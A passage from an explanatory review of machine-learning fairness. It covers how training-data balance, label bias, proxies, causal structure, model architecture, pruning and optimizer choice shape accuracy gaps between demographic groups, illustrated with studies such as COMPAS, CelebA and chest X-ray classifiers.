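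Chen and colleagues found that group size was a poor guide to accuracy when they predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. For book ratings, however, they found that adding more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap entirely.

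Developers can't easily tell in advance which of these situations they face. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that noise and bias are both defined by comparison with the best possible classifier, which is usually unavailable. Chen and colleagues tried three rough methods of estimating noise in the census data. All three suggested more noise for men than for women, but their upper limits for men ranged from 4% to 29%. A flattening learning curve is easier to observe, but it doesn't show whether noise or bias is stopping further improvement.

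In face recognition, researchers found some of the missing information. After the experiments with different ratios of men and women described above, Albiero and colleagues measured how much of each photograph shows a face rather than hair, neck or background. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that in a mugshot-style collection, the face filled 25% to 45% of the picture for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. Women's faces tended to be smaller, and their hair more often covered their ears and the sides of their faces.

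Albiero and colleagues then cropped every photograph to the same area and paired each woman's picture with a man's picture that showed nearly the same parts of the face. Among Black and white people, the system was now no more likely to miss a match between two pictures of the same woman than between two pictures of the same man. For Asian faces, which came from the web, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The researchers did not retrain the system, which had learned from a collection with far more men than women.

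The other kind of error, mistaking one person for another, remained more common for women because the system rated pictures of two different women as more alike, on average, than pictures of two different men. Matching men and women on face width, face shape or variation in face height made no visible difference. Among Black men, the pairs that the system came closest to confusing had much the same range of skin tones as ordinary pairs, which suggests that skin tone was not the cause. So it is easy to guess wrongly why a group's faces are harder to recognize.

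### Levelling down

Cutting group A to 625 examples is an extreme case of levelling down. Few lenders would do it deliberately, but some fairness methods have a similar effect. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients.

Suppose a program flags 90% of the white patients who will develop cancer and 70% of the Black patients who will. The developers lower the threshold for Black patients until the program flags 80%. Lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. The developers can close the remaining gap by raising the threshold for white patients until the program also flags 80% of those who will develop cancer. This second change makes the program miss ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, and it helps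 no Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to how developers choose models. Equal opportunity doesn't specify how high the two true positive rates should be, so developers look for the most accurate model that comes close to equality. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least when the model's confidence in it is low, and both groups have such predictions. Changing some in each group therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-served group's rate to match the other's, which would mean overruling predictions made with more confidence.

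Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated this with example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They used Fairlearn to enforce three criteria on census income data, and IBM's toolkit to rebalance a set of German credit records by reweighting them. Each time, the gap narrowed partly because the better-served group's rate fell. They call this levelling down, even though the other group gained, because they consider the loss unnecessary. It is harder to show that a loss is unnecessary when the model can't tell the groups apart. With the lender's single cutoff, for example, any change that helps one group hurts the other.

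Someone who values equality for its own sake might accept some loss to achieve it. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that this view can rarely justify levelling down in practice, especially in medicine, where better performance is valuable in itself. They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. In the cancer example, a minimum of 80% would protect Black patients without lowering the 90% rate for white patients.

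The problem can be worse in large neural networks, with accuracy falling for every group. These networks make almost no errors on their training images, so a method that tries to equalize the groups' errors there has almost nothing to correct. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) report in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that the gap appears on new images, where variance causes most of it.

Zietlow and colleagues tested oversampling, penalties for unequal errors, training on synthetic images, and other existing methods on the CelebA photographs, with men and women as the groups. All of the methods lowered accuracy for both groups compared with ordinary training. Equalized odds does not rule this out, since even a model that guesses at random satisfies it perfectly. The methods could still appear to improve fairness because accuracy fell further in the better-served group.

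This is compatible with the earlier experiments in which balancing raised accuracy for blond men. Those experiments measured each combination of sex and hair colour separately, and accuracy can rise for the few blond men while it falls for the many men with other hair colours. Zietlow and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they divided people into four groups by sex and label. They repeatedly checked which group did worst on held-out images and added synthetic images of that group. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

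When Zietlow and colleagues used only two groups and a smaller training set, the same method raised accuracy slightly for both the worse-served group and people overall, but the equal opportunity gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected this improvement. They therefore recommend judging a model by its worst-group accuracy, and collecting more data on the worst-served group even if the training set then no longer resembles the population.

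### Base rates can force a gap

Some gaps follow from arithmetic. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, so that pN people are truly positive. The model finds all but the false negatives, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) true positives, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the model's precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who are truly negative gives the false positive rate:

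FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. Suppose precision is 80% and the false negative rate is 20% in two groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 200 |
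| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20% to satisfy equalized odds. The model would then produce 160 false positives and 160 true positives in that group, so its precision there would fall to 50%.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used the formula to explain a dispute about the COMPAS risk-assessment program. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the program satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups.

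Both claims were consistent with the data. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's analysis, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal for the two groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The false negative rate was actually lower for Black defendants, which widens the difference. Chouldechova also cites Kleinberg and colleagues, who found a similar conflict for risk scores before anyone applies a threshold.

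The choice of criterion affects what happens to people. Suppose a court sentences everyone rated high-risk to 12 months and everyone else to 2. With the false positive rates in the table, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 4 months in the first group and 2.5 in the second. Equalizing the false positive rates removes that difference but makes a high-risk rating less reliable for one group.

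Joint balance gives both groups the same base rate in the training data, but it does not change the base rates among the people the model later classifies. If those rates differ between the groups, an imperfect model will fail at least one of these criteria however the developer balances the training set.

### Clues that nobody labelled

A developer can balance only what the dataset records. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether balancing recorded labels stops a model from exaggerating gender patterns. They used two collections of photographs of people, COCO, where the model names the objects in a picture, and imSitu, where it names the action. An earlier study found that imSitu showed women cooking twice as often as men, and that a model trained on it predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

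They measured bias by how accurately a second classifier, which they call the attacker, could predict a person's gender without the picture. In one test, the attacker received only the correct labels, such as "plate" and "fork". In another, it received only the first model's scores for those labels. The attacker's data contained equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time.

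A model's mistakes affect how much its output reveals, so the researchers compared the output with equally inaccurate labels, which they made by changing correct labels at random. They defined bias amplification as how much more often the attacker guessed correctly from the model's output than from these altered labels.

Wang and colleagues balanced the data by removing pictures until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women. The table shows how often the attacker was right.

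| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Pictures of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
| From the correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| From labels as inaccurate as the model | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| From the model's output | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
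| Amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the model's output still revealed a good deal, and amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features cause this. Suppose the pictures show equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in cooking scenes. The model can learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole collection, the model will then predict cooking too often for women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so developers have no record of most such clues and can't balance them.

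The researchers did not test the example of children directly, but another experiment supports the general idea. Completely covering every person in the COCO pictures with a black rectangle reduced amplification only from 9.9 points to 5.3, so some of the remaining clues were probably in the surroundings. Blacking out just the faces reduced it to 9.3.

The size of the amplification is less certain. The attacker received detailed scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Scores carry more information, so some of the measured amplification may come from that difference. A model's output can also reveal gender without the model making more mistakes about women, so amplification isn't the same as a gap in error rates. Balancing did reduce how much the COCO model revealed about gender in total, from 70.5% to 63.2%, even though amplification stayed the same.

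Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. They attached a "critic" that tried to guess gender from the model's internal representation, and trained the model to do its task while making the critic fail:

model's loss = task loss − λ × critic's loss

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding gender. Adversarial training on the original data reduced amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu. The model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true labels the model finds, fell by 1.2 points on COCO and 2.3 on imSitu. Adversarial training on balanced data reduced amplification to 2.5 points on COCO and 4.6 on imSitu, but F1 fell about 15 points below its original level on COCO and 10 on imSitu, mostly because balancing had removed so many pictures.

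### What causes what in the data

Whether balancing works also depends on how group, label and features come to be connected. Schrouff and colleagues showed this with variations on their images of handwritten digits with a misleading coloured strip. They applied joint balance and tested the models on images in which the colour was no longer related to the answer.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
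|---|---|---|
| Colour tied to the answer, not balanced | 72% | 38% |
| Colour tied to the answer, balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, with a second misleading clue | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, with colour set by both group and answer | 67% | 0% |

In the simple case, the colour depended only on the group, and the shape of the digit depended only on the answer. Once balancing broke the link between group and answer, the colour no longer helped predict the answer, so the model relied on the digit's shape.

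The second clue was a green cross at the top left or top right, and its position was also linked to both group and answer. The researchers balanced only group and answer, so the cross could still skew the model's predictions, as an unlabelled child in a cooking picture might.

In the last case, group and answer were each coded as 0 or 1, and one colour, say red, appeared only when both were 0. Balancing made group and answer independent, but every training image with a red strip still had the answer 0. In the test images, red could appear with either answer, so a model that had learned to predict 0 from red would misclassify every red image whose answer was 1. That would explain a worst-group accuracy of zero. A real dataset can have the same structure if a feature depends on both a person's group and the condition the model predicts.

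Schrouff and colleagues give sufficient conditions for joint balance to work. Some part of the input must carry the information about the label, and that part must be unrelated to group among examples with the same label. The rest of the input must depend on group alone. Their simple digit task meets these conditions because the choice of digit determines the shape on the page.

A gap can remain after balancing when the features help to cause the label. For example, the text of an Amazon review influences whether readers rate it helpful. Suppose reviews from two groups are equally well written, but a smaller share of group B's reviews are rated helpful. To equalize the shares, a developer must give more weight to B's helpful reviews, which tend to be better written. Good writing is now more common in B in the balanced data, so balancing has created a new link between group and writing quality.

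Schrouff and colleagues tested such a task by adding artificial group markers to common words in Amazon reviews. Switching from balancing the labels alone to joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40%. But the fairer model was also weak, as accuracy on data like each model's training data fell from 66% to 57%.

Balancing the labels alone can make the groups less equal. Suppose a dataset has 300 positive and 900 negative examples. All the positives and 300 of the negatives belong to group B, which therefore makes up 600 of the 1,200 examples, or 1/2. A developer who randomly drops 600 negatives to equalize the labels keeps 300 positives and 300 negatives, of which about 100 belong to B. Group B now makes up 400 of 600 examples, or 2/3. (Schrouff and colleagues use the same proportions but print the result as 1/3.)

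Nobody knows the full causal structure behind real photographs. Schrouff and colleagues returned to the task of detecting blond hair in CelebA. Joint balance raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy to 73%.

To look for the cause of the remaining gap, the researchers trained a model on the original data with a penalty for any difference in its scores between men and women with the same hair label. The gap in equalized odds fell from 0.243 to 0.001. This was an example of levelling down, because worst-group accuracy also fell to 15%, half the figure for ordinary training. The researchers took the result as a sign that some other attribute connected to both sex and hair colour was still influencing the model.

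### Wrong labels and proxies

All the methods so far treat the recorded labels as correct. Suppose 60% of applicants in group B with a certain credit record repay, but the lender has wrongly recorded a fifth of those repayers as defaulters. The recorded repayment rate is then 48%, and a model with a threshold of 50% refuses all of these applicants. Ten times as many records with the same fault would only make the estimate of 48% more precise. This fault is different from greater random noise in one group's outcomes, although *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* notes that researchers often call both label bias.

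Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared the harm from different defects by adding them to training data. They used seven datasets, two of them medical images, and left the test data unaltered. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group, and in others they kept everyone but changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. The table shows the resulting gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows how well a classifier could identify a person's group from the other features, measured by AUC.

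| Dataset and groups | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, by race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rates, by race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
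| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German credit, by age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, by skin tone | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data barely changed most of the gaps. Wrong labels had a much larger effect. In the income data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much as removing every woman.

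Label bias had a worse effect when the data contained strong proxies for group membership. If the other features reveal who belongs to group B, a model can learn to give B fewer positive predictions and leave A's unchanged. Otherwise, the wrong labels also lower its predictions for similar people in A. In the employment data, where proxies were weak, the true positive rate fell in both groups as label bias increased. The gap stayed small partly because the advantaged group was harmed too, which did not help the people with the wrong labels.

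Ceccon and colleagues confirmed the role of proxies by removing, one at a time, the features most closely related to group membership. Label bias then had less effect on the gap. A developer who suspects biased labels might therefore remove strong proxies, but should check each group's true positive rate to see whether the disadvantaged group has gained.

They also conclude that when as few as 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, it can be better to leave the group out of training. The evidence is weak. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in most of them the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

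The finding about under-representation also needs care, because the disadvantaged group was small to begin with in several of the datasets. It made up 11% of the people in the employment data and 14% of the images of skin conditions. There, the experiment compares a few examples with none, rather than a balanced dataset with an unbalanced one. The chest X-rays were closer to an even split, and the gap did grow when the researchers removed women, in line with Larrazabal and colleagues' results. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. They advise developers to save well-labelled examples from a disadvantaged group for testing when such examples are scarce.

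## How much do architecture and training choices matter when the data stay the same?

Different networks trained on the same examples can produce very different performance gaps between groups. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), the computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. She argues that some design choices do more harm than others, and that changing the design can be less work than collecting comprehensive data.

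Hooker also says that resampling or reweighting can fix a bias only if the developer knows in advance which attributes are responsible and has complete labels for those attributes and all their proxies. For example, if a speech classifier fails people with a certain accent, its developer can't give their recordings more weight without first noticing the problem and labeling every speaker's accent. *Bias in the Machine?* adds that developers rarely meet these conditions. Some newer methods relax the requirement for complete labels. For instance, Jain and colleagues' method for deleting harmful examples also worked with guessed group labels.

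Some of the researchers behind the best evidence for the data view agree with Hooker. In *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021) revisit their experiment with the mix of men and women in chest X-ray datasets. They write that data matter but are "definitely not the only factor", and that developers often can't obtain a perfectly balanced dataset.

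### A gap with perfect data

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) includes a theorem that a limited family of models can produce a gap between groups even with ideal data. Suppose a lender knows what percentage of available credit each applicant uses, and these percentages are spread evenly from 0% to 100% in both groups. Everyone in group A who uses less than 50% repays, as does everyone in group B who uses between 25% and 75%. No one else repays.

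The lender's model can use only one cutoff per group, though the cutoffs can differ. A cutoff of 50% makes no errors in A. In B, the best it can do is approve everyone below 75%, which wrongly approves the quarter of the group who use less than 25%. The error rates are 0% and 25%, and adding a million correct records from each group would not change them. Allowing the model two cutoffs per group would remove the gap.

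Modern neural networks are flexible enough to learn both patterns, so this cause of bias should matter less for them. But with limited data, two flexible networks can still generalize differently to new people.

### Testing 29 architectures

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022), Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues tested how much the choice of network affects bias in face identification, the task of finding a person in a gallery of photographs. They used subsets of two collections, CelebA and VGGFace2, with equal numbers of men and women. They trained 29 architectures, including older convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate every patch to the others. They also varied the loss function, the optimizer (the procedure for adjusting the model's numbers) and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), for a total of 355 training runs.

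Their main measure of bias was rank disparity. The network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and two photographs are close if their lists are similar. A photograph's rank is the number of photographs of other people that are closer to it than the nearest photograph of the same person. A rank of 0 means the closest photograph shows the right person, and any higher rank is an error.

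rank disparity = |average rank of men's photographs − average rank of women's photographs|

Rank disparity can be 0 even when error rates differ between groups. If four photographs of men have ranks of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and four of women have ranks of 0, 1, 1 and 2, both averages are 1 and the rank disparity is 0, but the error rates are 25% for men and 75% for women. Rank disparity also doesn't show which group a network serves better, because it is an absolute value.

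Among models with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2. A developer who picks the most accurate network therefore may not get the fairest one. The most accurate models also had low disparity on VGGFace2, but not on CelebA.

### Searching for a fairer network

Dooley and colleagues then searched automatically for better networks. They started from the Dual Path Network (DPN), which had the lowest error on both collections. Its basic block, which repeats throughout the network, has three operations. They allowed nine options for each operation, which gave 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible architectures. The search also covered the loss function, optimizer and learning rate, and its goal was to find combinations with both low error and low rank disparity.

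The researchers compared the results with three standard debiasing methods. One randomly changes some training labels in the better-served group. Another changes the loss function so that the network separates people in the worse-served group more clearly. The third, SensitiveNets, is designed to remove information about group membership from the network's features. Each table cell shows the error rate, then the rank disparity.

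| VGGFace2 | Searched network | DPN | ReXNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 3.66%; 0.23 | 3.56%; 0.27 | 4.09%; 0.27 | 5.47%; 0.38 |
| Changed labels | 4.95%; 0.18 | 5.87%; 0.32 | 5.73%; 0.45 | 5.75%; 0.44 |
| Changed loss | 4.14%; 0.25 | 6.06%; 0.36 | 5.47%; 0.26 | 5.23%; 0.25 |
| SensitiveNets | 6.20%; 0.41 | 4.76%; 0.34 | 4.75%; 0.25 | 5.03%; 0.30 |

| CelebA | Searched network 1 | Searched network 2 | Searched network 3 | ArcFace |
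|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 3.25%; 2.18 | 4.14%; 2.27 | 3.22%; 1.96 | 11.30%; 4.6 |
| Changed labels | 5.20%; 0.03 | 12.27%; 5.46 | 12.42%; 4.50 | 13.56%; 2.70 |
| Changed loss | 3.45%; 2.28 | 4.50%; 2.50 | 3.80%; 4.16 | 9.90%; 5.60 |
| SensitiveNets | 3.45%; 2.18 | 3.99%; 2.12 | 3.29%; 2.09 | 9.10%; 3.00 |

On VGGFace2, the searched network without debiasing had lower error and lower disparity than any standard network with debiasing. Compared with the DPN without debiasing, though, its disparity was only slightly lower and its error was slightly higher. On CelebA, the searched networks did much better than ArcFace, the only standard baseline in this comparison. But Dooley and colleagues elsewhere report an error of 4.35% for ArcFace with the same training procedure, so the version in the table may have been a weak baseline.

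The lowest disparity on CelebA, 0.03, came from applying the changed labels to the first searched network, which also raised that network's error from 3.25% to 5.20%. The same label change made both error and disparity much worse in the other two searched networks. These results are therefore better evidence that data and architecture interact than that architecture can replace work on the data.

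The searched networks also had smaller gaps than standard networks on two further collections, one labelled by race and one by age, although the search had considered only sex. A second model could correctly predict a person's sex from the last layer's output only 70% of the time for the VGGFace2 network, compared with 86–91% for versions of the DPN. But because the search tuned the loss function and optimizer as well as the architecture, the improvement can be attributed only to the combination of all three.

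### Which group does a network favour?

LeCun argued that the choice of network type would not in itself bias a system towards certain people. Rank disparity can't be used to test this because it doesn't show which group a system favours. Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*. They trained or fine-tuned ten models to classify faces as male or female, using the same 17,463-image collection each time, and tested them on seven other collections.

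One of their models was a vision transformer pretrained on other faces, which can summarize an image with a single vector or with the average of its patch vectors. The classifier tended to be less accurate for men when it used the single vector, and was less accurate for women on most test sets when it used the average. In a small convolutional network, adding skip connections tended to raise accuracy for women and lower it for men. A design choice can therefore change which group is classified more accurately, even if nobody intends it to.

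Jaiswal and colleagues also found smaller gaps in larger models and suggest that size may be the key to reducing them, but their larger models had also learned from far more data before fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found no consistent benefit from size in models that process both images and text. The average gap fell from 10.5 to 3.2 percentage points between the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but rose from 3.9 to 7.3 between the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6.

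Differences in results between convolutional networks and transformers can have several causes. In *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) tested systems that distinguish a live face from a photograph, video or mask held up to a camera. They trained the systems on African and East Asian faces, and the tests also included Central Asian faces. A convolutional network rejected 10.44% of live Central Asian faces, compared with 2.89% for a transformer.

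Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but they differed in size as well as type. When each model's threshold was set so that it misclassified real and fake faces at equal rates, the overall error rates were only 1.90% for the convolutional network and 0.86% for the transformer. Much of the original difference therefore came from where the threshold was set, not from how well the networks could tell real faces from fake ones.

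A smaller transformer without pretraining rejected just 2.04% of the genuine Central Asian faces. But its average error rate was 1.35% for African faces and 0.41% for East Asian ones, compared with 0.66% and 0.53% for the pretrained transformer. The smaller model's overall accuracy could also drop from 96% to 92% when the researchers restarted training. So some of an architecture's apparent advantage may come from the additional data used to pretrain it.

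### Training choices and rare examples

Several common training choices can do the most harm to people who are rare in the data, partly because rare examples carry little weight in the average loss. For instance, halving the loss on 1% of the data typically lowers the average by only about 0.5%.

Stopping training early can add to the problem, because networks often learn common patterns before rare ones. Developers usually stop when accuracy on held-out data levels off. If more training would raise accuracy from 50% to 90% for a group that makes up 1% of those data, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. But longer training does not always help. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, sampling rare groups more often worked much worse when the model could fit its training data too closely.

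Hooker's *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* also warns about differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The usual method caps how much each example can influence each update to the model, then adds random noise. Suppose the cap lets each person's record change a number in the model by 1, and the noise is typically about 20. The noise is then only 4% of the combined change from 500 people whose records change the number in the same direction. With five such people, it is four times their combined change, and the model may never learn the pattern.

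The same problem can arise when developers compress a model to run on a phone. One method, pruning, removes the weights (adjustable numbers) closest to zero. Weights that help with only a few examples may seem dispensable because removing them barely affects average accuracy.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested how pruning a model's weights affects its detection of blond hair in CelebA. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning to separate its effects from chance. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but error rates rose much more for some groups than for others. The table gives error rates before and after pruning, with the later rates calculated from the paper's percentage increases.

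| Group | False positives, before → after | False negatives, before → after | All errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.7% → 67.9% | 2.37% → 2.95% |
| Women | 4.12% → 4.38% | 19.1% → 26.8% | 7.15% → 8.91% |
| Younger men | 0.81% → 0.85% | 60.5% → 66.0% | 2.28% → 2.46% |
| Older men | 1.12% → 2.26% | 66.9% → 71.5% | 2.50% → 3.73% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize that after pruning, the false positive rate rose by about 50% for men and 6% for women. They link this to the rarity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training pictures, while blond women make up 14%. But false positives for men are non-blond men labeled as blond, and non-blond men are common in the data. The pruned model also missed blond men more often, but the increase was larger for blond women (7.7 percentage points against 5.3). The difference by age is clearer, since total errors rose by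 almost half for older men and by only 8% for younger men.

Milder compression had little effect. Storing each weight with less precision left accuracy at 94.65% and changed the models' usual answer on only about 400 pictures, compared with 5,057 after 95% pruning. Pictures with rare attributes were overrepresented among those whose answers changed. Developers could look for problems by inspecting the pictures with changed answers, which requires no group labels and so avoids the second of Hooker's conditions. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that careful pruning and further training can remove up to 90% of the weights without adding bias, so the compression method matters as well as the amount.

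### Which training choices matter most?

Tan and colleagues compared four optimizers, six batch sizes (the number of examples processed before each model update) and four network depths on seven image datasets. They measured how much accuracy and fairness varied with each choice. The optimizer caused the largest variation in 23 of 35 comparisons.

No optimizer was best on every dataset. AdamW gave the smallest accuracy gap between men and women on FairFace (0.6 percentage points) but the largest on Facet (6.8 points). An experiment that uses only one optimizer may therefore make a debiasing method look better or worse than it is.

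Some of the differences were probably due to chance. In a test on skin lesions, the average gap between older and younger patients ranged from 3.4 to 5.3 points depending on the optimizer. But across repeated training runs with the same optimizer, the gap had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 3.2 points. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) attributes much of the unfairness observed in classifiers to variation between models.

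Tan and colleagues also found that many debiasing methods did not reliably beat ordinary training with well-chosen settings. Resampling the groups improved results for the worse-served group on only three of the seven datasets. RandAugment, which randomly distorts training pictures, improved results for that group on six and made no difference on the seventh. Changing the data can therefore help even when the mix of people stays the same.

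### The reply from the data side

Someone who attributes the bias to data can still accept that networks differ. Dooley and colleagues used equal numbers of men and women, but the photographs of women may still have been less informative. Albiero and colleagues found that photographs of women in other collections tend to show less of the face. One network may perform better than another on such pictures, but better pictures might narrow the gap for both.

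Gwilliam and colleagues' experiments, which varied the racial mix of the training data, seem to support this reply, because the results clustered by training data rather than by method. However, the methods all used the same main network and differed in the loss function, so the experiments could not show how much architecture matters. Larrazabal and colleagues' chest X-ray result held for three architectures, but all three were convolutional.

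### Separating the effects of data and architecture

To compare the two influences, researchers would need to train every architecture on every version of the data, several times each, and test all the models on the same pictures. They could then divide the variation in the gap into four parts:

gap = overall average + effect of data + effect of architecture + interaction + chance

The interaction is how much the effect of one choice depends on the other. Suppose two networks, each trained on two versions of a dataset, have these average gaps in accuracy.

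| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 10 points | 6 points | 8 points |
| Balanced data | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Average | 7 points | 5 points | 6 points |

The squared differences between the four gaps and their average add up to 16 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 24. Data account for 16 of this, or two-thirds, because each row's average is 2 points from the overall average (4 × 2² = 16). Architecture accounts for 4, and the interaction between data and architecture for the other 4. Network 2 has a smaller gap than Network 1 on the original data, but the two networks have the same gap once the data are balanced.

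These shares depend on which architectures and datasets the researchers include. If the second dataset were almost the same as the first, with gaps of 9 and 5 points, architecture would account for 94% of the variation and data for 6%. A study that tests 29 architectures on one data mixture, or one architecture on 89 mixtures, can't show whether architecture or data has the larger influence in general.

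In a rough calculation from Tan and colleagues' results, differences between datasets account for about 88% of the variation in the average gap across seven datasets and four optimizers. The optimizer alone accounts for 1%, and the other 11% is a mixture of chance and interaction between dataset and optimizer. But the datasets involve different tasks and groups, from wavy hair in men and women to skin disease in younger and older patients. The 88% therefore includes differences in task difficulty and doesn't show how much developers could narrow the gap by rebalancing any one dataset.

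A better design would keep the task constant and vary only the mix of people in the training data. Alloula and colleagues measured the effect of this mix as the slope of a group's performance against its share of the data. Repeating this measurement with many architectures would show whether some are less sensitive to an unequal mix. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) suggests that some are, because some facial-expression classifiers partly compensated for imbalances in the data, although none did so completely.

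In *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024), Sheng, Yang and colleagues came closer to the full design. They classified five skin diseases and measured the accuracy gap between patients with light and dark skin. They started with MobileNetV2, a standard network, and tried several combinations of three changes: balancing the data, using a fairer loss function, and searching for a better architecture.

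| Changes | Overall accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.05% | 23.25 |
| Fairer loss | 81.34% | 21.05 |
| Balanced data and fairer loss | 82.14% | 15.28 |
| Searched architecture | 84.06% | 17.55 |
| All three | 84.24% | 15.14 |

Architecture search reduced the gap by 5.7 points when the researchers changed nothing else. After they had changed the data and the loss, it reduced the gap by only another 0.14 points, though it still raised overall accuracy by about two points. On this evidence, better data and a better architecture partly solve the same problem, so using both reduces the gap by less than the sum of their separate reductions.

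These numbers are uncertain, however. The two searches produced different architectures, and there is no result for balanced data alone. Judging from the reported accuracies, only about 1% of the test pictures came from dark-skinned patients, so a few pictures could change the gap noticeably. In another comparison, Sheng and colleagues report an average gap of 22.64 points, not 15.28, for MobileNetV2 with balanced data and the fairer loss. Replacing MobileNetV2 with the larger ResNet-34, with the same data and loss, raised accuracy there from 59% to 67% for dark-skinned patients and from 82% to 83% for light-skinned patients.

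## What can test data reveal, and what can they hide?

A test set does not change a model, but it affects which gaps people see and which models they keep.

Suppose a lender chooses between two models by comparing their overall error rates on test data. Model 1 makes errors on 4% of group A and 20% of group B, and Model 2 on 5% of A and 10% of B. If 95% of the test records come from A, the overall error rates are 4.8% for Model 1 and 5.25% for Model 2, so the lender picks Model 1. If half the records come from each group, the rates are 12% and 7.5%, so the lender picks Model 2. Changing the test set halves the error rate for B in the model the lender picks, even though the training data are the same.

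The lender could avoid the problem by reporting each group's error rate separately, but only if the test data include enough people from group B and have group labels. Idrissi and colleagues likewise found that group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training one.

### Gender Shades

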